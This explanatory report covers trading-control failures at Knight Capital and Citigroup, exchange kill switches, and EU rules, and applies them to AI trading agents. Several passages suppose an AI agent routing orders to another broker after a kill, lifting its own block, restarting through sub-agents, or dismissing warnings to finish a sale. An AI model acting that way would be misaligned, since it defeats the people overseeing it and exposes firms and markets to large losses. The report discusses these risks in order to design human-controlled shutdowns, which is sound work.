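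An engineering blog post, *The Knight Capital Disaster*, says at second or third hand that a faulty installation script reported success after failing to reach one server, and that staff first suspected new trading algorithms and switched those off. The SEC's order does not confirm either detail, and the post gives the number of servers as ten instead of eight.

### Detecting a fault, finding it and stopping it

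Knight's best chance to detect the fault came before the market opened at 9:30, when fixing it would have cost almost nothing, but the firm missed it. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that employees and exchange officials were sending alarmed messages within minutes of the opening.

Finding the source took much longer. Clearer records would have helped, such as a 33 Account that showed which system produced each position. Still, no firm can be sure of finding every fault quickly.

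Knight's most expensive failure was having no tested way to stop trading before it found the source of the problem. If it had stopped all trading at 9:35, when the exchange called, it would have lost about $51 million instead of more than $460 million, assuming the losses built up evenly. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because trading volume was lower in the first few minutes.

Halting trading on a false alarm would have cost Knight much less than the fault did. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) puts Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 at $289 million, which is about $4.6 million per trading day. At its average pace, the fault cost Knight that much in less than half a minute. A needless halt might also have driven customers away, but Knight could have afforded quite a few such halts for what it lost in this accident.

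Stopping only SMARS would have caused less disruption than stopping the whole firm, because SMARS usually accounted for about 1% of US share trading, compared with 10% for all of Knight. But staff had to know that SMARS was the source of the problem. They could have stopped all of the firm's trading without knowing the cause, then restarted each system once they had checked it.

People may hesitate to halt trading because they expect blame if the fault turns out to be minor. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the NYSE, which stopped trading for several hours in July 2015 because of a technical problem. Critics had attacked Knight for not stopping soon enough, but a New York Times opinion piece treated the NYSE's halt as an overreaction. Allspaw and three colleagues thought the halt was a success because the exchange had accepted a definite loss to avoid a possibly larger one. A firm can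 make this decision easier by agreeing in advance on a loss or position size at which staff must stop trading, even if they don't understand the problem.

### Selling what Knight had bought

When the orders stopped, Knight had about $6.65 billion of positions to unwind. It had entered many of them at bad prices because its own trades had moved the market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

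The NYSE cancelled trades only if the price was at least 30% from the day's opening price. Six of the 140 securities it reviewed qualified. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount.

Knight first announced a loss of $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported the later figure of $461.1 million, plus a $143 million charge for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. On 6 August, investors supplied $400 million for preferred stock convertible into 267 million ordinary shares, at about $1.50 each. Knight's shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the accident.

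### What the market access rule requires

The SEC already had a rule for this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which it introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The table compares the rule's main requirements, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), with what the SEC found at Knight.

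| The broker must | At Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm | No firm-wide limit could block an order |
| Reject orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates | SMARS had no adequate check on the orders it sent |
| Keep a written description of its controls | The description was incomplete and partly wrong |
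| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews did not consider that SMARS might malfunction |
| Have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | He certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may assign some regulatory checks, such as those on restricted securities, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the assigning broker remains responsible for them. It may not assign the financial limits to anyone. If a hedge fund's AI sends orders through a broker's connection, neither the fund nor the AI's supplier may control the broker's capital limit.

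Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch this fault because the 212 customer orders were legitimate and SMARS generated the excess orders. SMARS was the last step before the market, so the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check there, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight also limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders like these 212, which arrived before the opening and were due to trade in the opening auction.

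Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Allspaw objected that words such as "reasonably designed" let a regulator judge controls by how things turned out. That is a fair concern about some of the findings, but it is less convincing for the missing capital limit, because the rule explicitly required one before the accident.

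Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* now describes periodic tests of these controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

### When the fault is in an AI system

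Knight's engineers could, in principle, have found the fault by comparing the files on eight servers. If an AI agent starts buying the wrong shares, there may be no faulty file to find. The cause could be a misleading document, an ambiguous instruction or a change the model's supplier made overnight, and the agent may behave differently when staff try to reproduce the problem. An asset manager that uses one has even more reason than Knight did to have a shutdown that staff can use before they know the cause, and to practise using it.

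Restoring an earlier version can also fail with AI. Suppose a firm updates its agent's model and, on the same day, changes the order form to take sizes in thousands of dollars instead of shares. The agent malfunctions, and staff restore the old model but not the old form. The agent then enters "5,000" to buy 5,000 shares at $50 each, and the firm buys $5 million of stock instead of $250,000.

The final check that Knight lacked would also work for an AI system, because it only requires counting shares. If a portfolio manager has approved a purchase of 200,000 shares, a limit on the running total can block any order that would exceed that number, whatever the agent's reason for placing it. The total should include orders still waiting at the exchange, which Knight's position limits did not count.

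Counting shares would not reveal the mistake if the agent bought 200,000 shares of the wrong company. Knight's trades were obviously wrong once someone compared them with the customers' orders. An AI system's mistaken trade may be the approved size, at a normal price and accompanied by a persuasive written explanation, so someone who understands the investment has to recognise the mistake.

A second technician could have prevented Knight's accident by checking that every server had the new code. The same check on an AI system can show whether every server runs the approved model, but not whether the model will make good decisions.

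## Exchange kill switches: what pressing one does and does not stop

Knight Capital's staff had no prepared way to stop trading while they searched for the fault. Exchanges such as CME and Cboe offer firms a kill switch for these emergencies, but even some unfilled orders can remain active after a firm presses it.

CME Group runs several large US futures exchanges. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Asset managers use index futures, for example, to protect a share portfolio against a fall in the market. CME's Kill Switch contains no AI and treats an AI agent's orders like any other orders.

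### Who can press CME's Kill Switch

The switch works at three levels, according to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*. The lowest is a single connection to the exchange. The next is the trading firm, which may have many connections. The highest is the clearing firm, which guarantees the trades of one or more trading firms and must pay if they cannot. A kill at one level also stops everything below it.

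A clearing firm's risk administrators automatically have access to CME's kill switch. They can stop one connection, one trading firm or every firm the clearing firm guarantees. A trading firm's administrators can stop only their own firm or its connections, and only if the clearing firm has given them access. CME's own staff can stop trading at any of these levels. An asset manager that trades through a broker's connection may therefore have no switch of its own and have to call the broker.

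A clearing firm can stop a trading firm only on exchanges where it guarantees that firm's trades. For example, a trading firm might use one clearing firm for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and another for the Chicago Board of Trade, which CME Group also owns. If the first clearing firm presses the kill switch, the trading firm can still trade on the Chicago Board of Trade.

Administrators have to send a separate instruction for each connection they want to stop. If they don't know which one is at fault, stopping the whole firm is quicker. A firm that gives each AI agent its own connection can stop one agent without interrupting the rest of its business. If the agent shares a connection with an ordinary rebalancing program, the switch stops both.

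### What CME cancels and what it leaves

When someone presses the kill switch, CME blocks new orders in less than a second, according to CME Group's *Kill Switch*. Cancelling existing orders can take longer, so some may still be filled after the block begins. CME rejects each new order with a message that identifies the level of the kill and the type of administrator who triggered it. Staff at the trading firm can then tell whether to call their clearing firm or a colleague. An AI agent might treat the rejection as a technical error and try another broker.

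The switch cancels day orders, which expire at the end of the session, and good-till orders, which can stay open much longer. It does not cancel mass quotes, which are single messages containing many prices at which a firm offers to trade. Market makers use mass quotes to keep hundreds of prices up to date. Once the switch is pressed, the firm can send only the messages that keep its connection open, so it cannot withdraw its quotes over that connection.

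CME has a separate tool called Mass Quote Protection. In a survey by FIA (2025), CME described it as a post-trade check that automatically cancels a customer's quotes and makes the customer wait before sending more. But the customer has to set it up beforehand, and it acts only in certain situations. These limits matter far more to a market maker than to an asset manager that never sends mass quotes.

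Pressing CME's kill switch also does not cancel waiting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. Suppose an agent has left a good-till order to buy 100 futures contracts, and staff discover overnight, while the market is closed, that the order is a mistake. If they press the switch then, the agent can no longer send orders, but the existing order remains and could be filled at the opening.

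The switch does work during most of the pre-opening period, so staff can use it to cancel the order until 30 seconds before trading begins. In a 2024 technical version of its instructions, CME Group tells firms to confirm the status of their orders with its support centre. It also offers all its risk tools only on a "best-efforts basis", which is another reason to check.

Cutting the agent's connection can leave orders in place, so it is not a good substitute for the kill switch. CME Group's *Risk Management Services* describes a cancel-on-disconnect service that cancels day orders when a registered connection fails unexpectedly. The service does not cancel good-till orders, and an orderly logout does not trigger it.

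A blocked connection can resume trading only after the kill is lifted at every level where it applies. Suppose a trading firm stops one connection, and its clearing firm then stops the whole trading firm. When the clearing firm lifts its kill, the other connections can trade again, but the first stays blocked until the trading firm lifts its own.

A trading firm's administrators can see a clearing firm's kill but cannot remove it. They can remove one another's kills, though. If a risk manager stops an agent and the trader who runs it is also an administrator, the trader can switch it back on. The firm should therefore be careful about whom it makes an administrator.

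### Controls at Cboe, Trading Technologies and BrokerTec

Firms can cancel more selectively on the Cboe Futures Exchange. According to Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*, a trading firm can cancel a single order or all its orders in one product or account. Blocking new orders is optional. If staff cancel an agent's orders without blocking new ones, the agent can send the same orders again a moment later.

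A clearing firm that blocks a trading firm at Cboe has to contact the exchange's trade desk to lift the block, but a trading firm that blocks itself can lift the block by sending an electronic message. An AI agent with full use of the firm's connection might be able to send that message, so the firm should make sure the agent can't.

Trading Technologies makes software that traders use to reach many exchanges. Risk administrators at a company that uses the software can disable trading for the whole company, one user or one account. Its instructions list cancelling orders and stopping a running algorithm as separate actions, so a trader has to do both.

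BrokerTec, a CME-owned market for government bonds, has a slower procedure. Under its *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), a customer telephones and sends an email with each order's number, price and amount. Before cancelling anything, staff confirm that the caller has authority and that the orders are still unfilled, and a supervisor checks the decision.

These checks make it harder for an impostor or a confused employee to cancel good orders, but they may take several minutes. BrokerTec requires customers who trade by algorithm to have their own kill switch, so its procedure is mainly a backup. It may ask customers why their own switch failed. Customers also need a list of their orders that does not depend on the system that has broken. Many exchanges supply this through a "drop copy", a live duplicate of a firm's order and trade messages.

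### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers usually call RTS 6, sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. A firm that also trades outside CME could not meet this duty with CME's switch alone.

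Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, a firm that wants to stop one algorithm has to guess which orders came from it or cancel every order. The record is harder to keep if an AI agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its task. The firm should label every order with the sub-agent that created it, the main agent and the person in charge.

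The article covers only unexecuted orders. Article 14 requires the firm to have a policy for using the kill switch and another way to manage its orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

Under Article 16, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor algorithmic trading as it happens. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. The people who receive the alert must act "as soon as possible", but the article sets them no fixed deadline. If a fault loses $1 million a minute, the firm would lose about $83,000 in the five seconds before the alert and another $1 million for every minute its staff take to decide what to do.

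### Stopping an AI agent completely

An exchange can stop only the orders that reach it. To stop an AI agent, its firm also has to shut down the agent itself and block all of the agent's other routes to the market.

| Step | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent's schedule and sub-agents | Prevents new tasks and automatic restarts | Orders already sent |
| Revoke its trading credentials | Prevents it from logging in to send orders | Waiting orders, and any other login it can use |
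| Block orders at the firm's gateway | Stops every order that passes through the gateway | Waiting orders, and any route around the gateway |
| Cancel orders at brokers and exchanges | Removes waiting orders | Completed purchases and sales |
| Reconcile fills | Establishes what the firm now owns and owes | The risk of those holdings |
| Decide about positions | Keeps, hedges or sells each holding | Losses already made |

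The gateway is the last of the firm's own computers that an order passes through before reaching the market. In an emergency, staff should usually block it first, because they can do this without knowing which agent is responsible. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms. Many of them checked orders on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. A block at the same point would stop an agent's orders, unless the agent could log in to a broker directly.

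Halting the main agent may not stop its sub-agents. A scheduler, a program that starts tasks at set times, could also restart the main agent five minutes later. Staff need a list of everything that the agent can start or that can start it.

If staff share a login with the agent, revoking its credentials can lock them out before they have cancelled its orders. Staff should have their own login, and preferably a second way to reach the exchange. FIA recommends that exchanges let firms view and cancel orders independently of their trading systems. It also says that an exchange should never reject a cancellation because a firm has reached its message limit. Otherwise, an agent that floods the exchange with orders could use up the allowance that staff need to cancel them.

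The firm then has to work out what it owns, because the agent's log may miss orders that the exchange filled before the cancellation arrived. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own records with those of brokers and trading venues, and to do so in real time when the brokers and venues supply the information in real time.

These steps must all work without the agent's cooperation, because the model has to interpret a typed instruction to stop like any other message. The agent may not read it until it finishes its current task, or it might take "stop" to mean that it should first complete a half-finished trade. Likewise, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advises firms to keep the power to suspend a rented algorithm without the supplier's consent.

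### When cancelling an order adds risk

A hedge is a position that offsets the risk of another. Suppose a fund wants to own $10 million of a company's shares without exposure to a general fall in the market. Its agent buys the shares on a stock exchange and sells $10 million of index futures at CME.

Suppose an agent is buying $10 million of shares and selling $10 million of futures to protect against a fall in the market. Staff notice something odd and press CME's switch when the agent has bought $8 million of the shares and sold $2 million of the futures. CME cancels the order for the remaining futures, which leaves $6 million of shares unprotected. CME's switch does not stop orders on the share exchange, so the agent buys the last $2 million of shares and the unprotected amount rises to $8 million. A 5% market fall would then cost the fund about $400,000. It would have cost very little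 if the agent had completed both trades.

Staff cannot sell the missing futures over the same connection, because CME rejects all new orders during a kill, including those that would reduce risk. They can sell the futures over a connection that the kill does not cover or through another broker, or they can sell the shares instead.

The risk of breaking a hedge does not justify leaving a faulty agent running. To manage that risk, firms should label related orders in advance so that staff can stop both halves together and immediately see what remains unprotected.

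### What a slow stop costs

A simple formula gives the approximate cost of a runaway system:

loss ≈ loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + cost of unwinding

Suppose a faulty agent buys $50 million of an index fund every minute and overpays by 2%, so it loses $1 million a minute. The longer it runs, the more the firm has to sell afterwards. The rule of thumb that trading desks use for the price impact of an order also gives a rough cost for this sale:

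unwinding cost ≈ position × daily volatility × √(position ÷ daily trading volume)

If the index fund has daily volume of $2 billion, a $500 million position is a quarter of a day's volume. The square root of a quarter is a half, so if daily volatility is 2%, selling the position costs about half of that, or 1% of the position's value, which is $5 million.

The table compares three responses to a fault. In the first, an automatic trigger detects the fault in five seconds and takes one more second to block orders. In the second, the alert goes to a person who has practised using the switch and is authorised to press it alone. In the third, nobody notices for three minutes, staff discuss the problem for five, and they take another two to reach someone who can stop the agent.

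| Response | Time | Loss while running | Position to sell | Cost of selling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 6 seconds | $100,000 | $5 million | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| Prepared person | 2 minutes | $2 million | $100 million | About $450,000 | About $2.45 million |
| Unprepared staff | 10 minutes | $10 million | $500 million | $5 million | $15 million |

The unprepared staff take 100 times as long as the automatic trigger to stop the agent, so the loss while it runs is also 100 times as large. The cost of selling is 1,000 times as large, because the firm has more to sell and gets a worse price for it.

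The evidence for the square-root rule is strong. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) confirms it for Apple shares and calls it "among the most robust regularities in finance", with support from thousands of instruments. The rule's estimates are still approximate because the full formula includes a multiplier that is only roughly one, according to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026). The $5 million could easily be $3 million or $8 million. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that researchers also disagree about why the rule holds, which makes it harder to know whether it would apply to an emergency sale in a disturbed market.

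That multiplier does not depend on how quickly the order trades, so selling slowly may save less than expected. Selling slowly also leaves the firm exposed to the market for longer. If staff sell the $500 million evenly over a full day, ordinary price movements would typically add or subtract about $5.8 million. Part of an order's impact also fades after the order ends, so if the agent's buying pushed the price up, some of that rise may disappear before staff sell anything.

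### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger needs a threshold. Suppose the agent normally buys no more than $2 million a minute. A trigger that fires when it buys more than $1 million in any five seconds leaves plenty of room for normal trading and would catch the $50 million-a-minute fault in just over a second. But it would miss a fault that made the agent buy $10 million a minute, or about $830,000 every five seconds. A second limit on the agent's total position, set at $20 million, would catch that fault after two minutes.

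A trigger based on losses is useful too, but the firm should not rely on it alone. An agent that buys heavily can push up the price of what it already owns, so its account may show a profit until the buying stops.

RTS 6 also requires an automatic cap on how many times a strategy can run without human attention. Once the strategy reaches the cap, the system disables it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The cap can catch a fault that repeats a small, normal-looking trade.

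Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each check is very reliable. A system that checks an agent every second during US trading hours makes about 5.9 million checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the switch, the firm will stop the agent needlessly about six times a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a needless stop and on what would happen without the trigger. If a needless stop costs $20,000 and the runaway fault in the example happens once every five years, the trigger saves almost $3 million a year on average compared with relying on unprepared staff. That is enough to cover nearly 150 false alarms a year. Compared with relying on a prepared person, the trigger saves only about $470,000 a year, enough to cover about 23. A firm with well-prepared people should therefore set a less sensitive trigger.

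Some false alarms cost far more than $20,000. They might leave a hedge half finished or keep clients out of the market, as Betterment's pause did in 2016. A firm can reduce the harm by responding in stages. At a lower threshold, the system might stop the agent from opening new positions but let it complete hedges. At a higher one, it would cancel all open orders and block new ones.

### Who decides, and how trading restarts

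In 2018, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, said that firms should have both manual and automatic kill switches and that someone should be responsible for them. But the FCA found that some of the firms it reviewed had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls that act before and after a trade.

One trained person should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, because the loss grows while they wait for an answer. FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to use a firm's own switch. The firm also has to name deputies for nights, holidays and lunch breaks, and promise staff it won't punish them for a reasonable false alarm.

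Restarting is less urgent than stopping, so the firm can require two people, at least one from outside the trading desk. The PRA expects a person to restart trading even after an automatic stop, and expects firms to identify in their written procedure who has that authority. An AI agent may be useful for detecting faults and could be allowed to trigger a stop, but it should not be able to lift one.

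RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, and the PRA expects them to measure how quickly the kill switch works. A good drill would start with an alert and end when staff have confirmed every fill. It could include complications, such as an absent risk manager or a closed market. Firms should repeat the drill after changing the switch or its triggers, because ESMA says these changes may call for new tests.

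A test in a simulated market can miss problems such as an administrator whose access to the real exchange has expired. The FCA described firms that check new algorithms by placing small pilot trades in the live market. A firm could test its kill switch similarly, by placing an order for one futures contract far from the current price and making sure the switch removes it.

Before restarting an agent, staff should know what caused the fault, or at least have isolated the part that failed. They should also reconcile all fills, decide what to do with each position, and then clear the agent's unfinished tasks. An agent that stopped at 10:00 may still have a purchase on its list, based on 10:00 prices, and send it as soon as someone lifts the block at 14:00. Its memory may also include orders that the exchange has since cancelled. The firm can limit the damage from a mistaken restart by capping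 the agent's orders at a tenth of their usual size for the first day.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

Some legal scholars doubt that kill switches will work well for AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that if certain events trigger a switch, someone must anticipate and specify them, which may be impossible when an agent acts by itself in new situations. They also argue that restoring a system to an earlier state works only if that state is safe, and that an agent's irreversible actions may rule this out.

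Nobody can normally undo a completed trade, but a kill switch is still worth having because it prevents the next one. In the example, the automatic trigger reversed no purchases, yet it saved almost $15 million compared with relying on unprepared staff.

A kill switch only works if the harm builds up over time. If an AI agent places a single $500 million buy order and the market fills it within a second, there is nothing left to cancel. Pressing the switch also cannot undo a transfer of the client's money to a fraudster or a leak of the fund's trading plans. Only a hard limit that blocks the action beforehand protects in these cases, and an agent that does not need to move money should not be able to.

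Anticipating events is also less of a problem in trading than in many other uses of AI, because a limit on the agent's position works whether the cause is a coding error, a misleading document or an attack. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right about harm that does not show up in the numbers the firm monitors. An agent might, for example, slowly sell a fund's hedges over several weeks without breaching a daily limit. A person can still press a manual switch, but only after recognising the mistake.

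The point about safe states applies most clearly to complex portfolios. A fund that owns ordinary shares and has not borrowed can usually stop trading for a day without much danger. A fund that has sold options may need to adjust its hedges several times a day, so stopping its agent could quickly expose it to large losses. Such a fund should not let an agent run the strategy unless a trader or a simpler program can take over the hedging at short notice.

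## Citigroup: a trader dismisses the warnings

Checks at order entry can stop a mistake before anyone needs a kill switch. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but created orders for $444 billion. Hard limits blocked more than half of that amount, but the trader dismissed the warnings about the rest. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the remaining orders.

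The Citigroup incident was a human input error in conventional software and involved no AI. Two UK regulators fined the firm and described what happened in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

### A number in the wrong box

Citigroup was taking on about $1 billion of exposure to world share prices in a trade with a client. To offset part of that exposure, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order management system, PTE.

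PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created orders worth $444 billion across 349 companies.

Several fields on the screen showed the correct total. The trader checked only one, which needed a price from an outside data feed that was down that morning. PTE replaced the missing price with −1, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute".

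### 711 warnings in one window

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard limits and the rest were soft warnings. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour.

The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, would have been the most useful. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that PTE could not find the total.

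A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation. This one did show a total, about $196 billion for the 291 remaining orders, but the trader clicked "OK", so a better first window might not have been enough. Traders also had reason to expect false alarms. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

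The orders went to an execution algorithm, which began selling at 8:56:40 and was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The table shows the basket's path through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard limits blocked orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
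| That system suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm's slow schedule limited the damage. In almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, though that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

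### Which limits worked

PTE had two hard limits, but both applied to each company's shares separately, and it had none on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013. By the time of the accident, that limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the entire basket.

| Check | On 2 May 2022 | Effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
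| Value of the order in one company | Hard limit of $2 billion | With the next limit, blocked 58 orders | Reduced to $250 million |
| Number of shares in one company | Hard limit of 200 million | With the previous limit, blocked 58 orders | No change reported |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft limit of $100 million | Gave a warning without the total | Hard limit of $4 billion added |
| Order size compared with average daily volume | Soft limit of 30% | The trader dismissed the warnings | Hard limit of 95% added |
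| Price change since the order arrived | Suspension at 15% | Suspended 8 orders | Suspension at 5% |

The $2 billion limit was far too high to be useful, because it allowed an order in one company to be 34 times the size of the whole basket the trader had intended.

A hard limit of 95% of average daily volume would also have blocked every order. PTE already applied such a limit to orders that went to exchanges without passing through the algorithms, but not to orders like these.

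### Why nobody else stopped the orders

Within six seconds of the start, the algorithmic trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk usually monitored clients' orders. It saw the market falling, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, while answering clients who were also asking why. It did not connect the fall with the alerts on its system, which linked all the orders to a single trader.

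A third team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening a risk screen at 9:07 to check a junior colleague's booking of the client trade. They expected a positive position of just over $1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, and the selling ended at 9:10:30. At the average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

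### The market's fall and the penalties

London was closed for a public holiday, so trading across Europe was thin. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise, 2022) reported that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% before recovering most of the loss. Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges was about five times the average during the worst eight minutes, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

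Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold at the low prices bore losses from Citigroup's mistake. Citigroup itself lost $48 million.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reports a further fine of €350,000 from the Finnish exchange.

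Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt unit almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Markets Media (2024) reported that the unit had outsourced monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

The PRA's fine covered four years of weak controls as well as the accident. In August 2020, the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft limits on large trades. The same month, Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft warnings in PTE.

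### How to set the limits

A hard limit should be above any order the desk could sensibly place, so that it rarely blocks a good one. A soft warning should appear for orders that are unusual but may be correct. Between the two, a firm can require a second person's approval.

Suppose a desk sends 100 baskets a day, most of them worth about $60 million, and its largest genuine basket in recent years was $2.5 billion. It might set these thresholds:

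| Basket value | What the software does | Who can let the order through | Genuine baskets affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $200 million | Shows a warning | The trader | Five a day |
| Above $1 billion | Holds the order | A second person | One a month |
| Above $3 billion | Rejects the order | Nobody, unless risk staff first raise the limit | None in a normal year |

The desk also needs limits relative to average daily volume, the main measure that desks use to decide which orders go to a trader.

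Even a well-chosen hard limit misses many mistakes. If a Citigroup trader now typed an extra zero and turned $58 million into $580 million, the basket would still be under its $4 billion limit. Unless another limit blocked some of the orders, the trader would get only a soft warning, so it matters whether the trader can understand it.

A usable warning for the 2022 basket would have begun with "You are selling $444 billion, about 7,700 times this desk's usual basket." The details of the 349 orders could have gone underneath. Since the trader clicked past a total of $196 billion, the software should also require more than a click. It could require the trader to retype the intended value in dollars, then compare that value with the order.

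If the software can't calculate an order's total, it should hold the order. Citigroup's system replaced a missing price with −1 in one place and elsewhere let the trader dismiss a warning that contained no number. Holding every order with missing data could block many good trades when a price feed fails, so the desk needs a second source of prices.

### Who may raise a limit

Traders should not be able to raise their own limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup's share business made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Each change needed a committee's approval, but the traders did not know this and never asked for it. Only 31 were increases, but nobody independent had judged whether those were safe.

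A limit can also stay high after the reason for raising it has gone. Citigroup's algorithmic trading system originally suspended an order when the share's price had moved by 5%. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing violent price swings, and did not review it until after the accident. An increase like this should expire after a week or so unless someone outside the trading desk renews it.

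Firms also have to check that their limits are still switched on. In January 2021, Citigroup staff turned off a check that duplicated another, and a software bug disabled three more as well. Nobody noticed until May, when the firm generated more than a million orders in one company's shares and the exchange alerted it. Citigroup tested each system separately, so its tests did not show what would happen in later systems if a trader overrode a warning in PTE.

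### Approval by a second person

A second person helps only if they check the order independently. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2024, a Citigroup employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

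Suppose each of two people misses one error in ten. If they work independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the second person relaxes because someone has already checked, and misses half of the errors that reach them, five in a hundred get through. (The next section covers experiments on how carefully people review.)

The approver should therefore work from the original request. For the 2022 basket, they would have read how much the desk wanted to sell and typed that amount without seeing the trader's entry. The software would then have compared $58 million with $444 billion and blocked the order. Typing the amount takes longer than clicking "approve", which is another reason to require it only for the largest orders. An approver also has to be available on public holidays, or the order must wait.

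### The cost of limits that are too tight

If the desk in the example lowered its soft limit from $200 million to $50 million, it might get 60 warnings a day instead of five. With one serious mistake a year, one warning in 15,000 would be right, instead of one in 1,250. Traders would have even more reason to dismiss warnings without reading them.

A hard limit that is too low delays good trades. If shares typically move 1.5% in a day, holding up a $58 million hedge for ten minutes would typically gain or lose the desk about $120,000. Such delays may not cost money on average, but the hedge was meant to avoid the risk of these gains and losses.

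Blocking one order can also leave an offsetting order unmatched. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and resubmitted part of it in time, but did not see that the exchange had rejected the sale too. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

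Traders may respond to a tight limit by splitting an order into pieces that pass, which makes it harder to see the whole trade. The FCA's 2025 review found that most firms set separate limits for each type of algorithm and asset. A firm can then keep limits tight where orders are normally small without obstructing desks that place larger ones.

### When an AI system submits the order

An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds and might well notice that $196 billion was absurd. But if its task is to complete the sale and the software lets it override the warnings, it may do so. For any warning that a trader could dismiss, the firm should instead hold the agent's order until a person decides.

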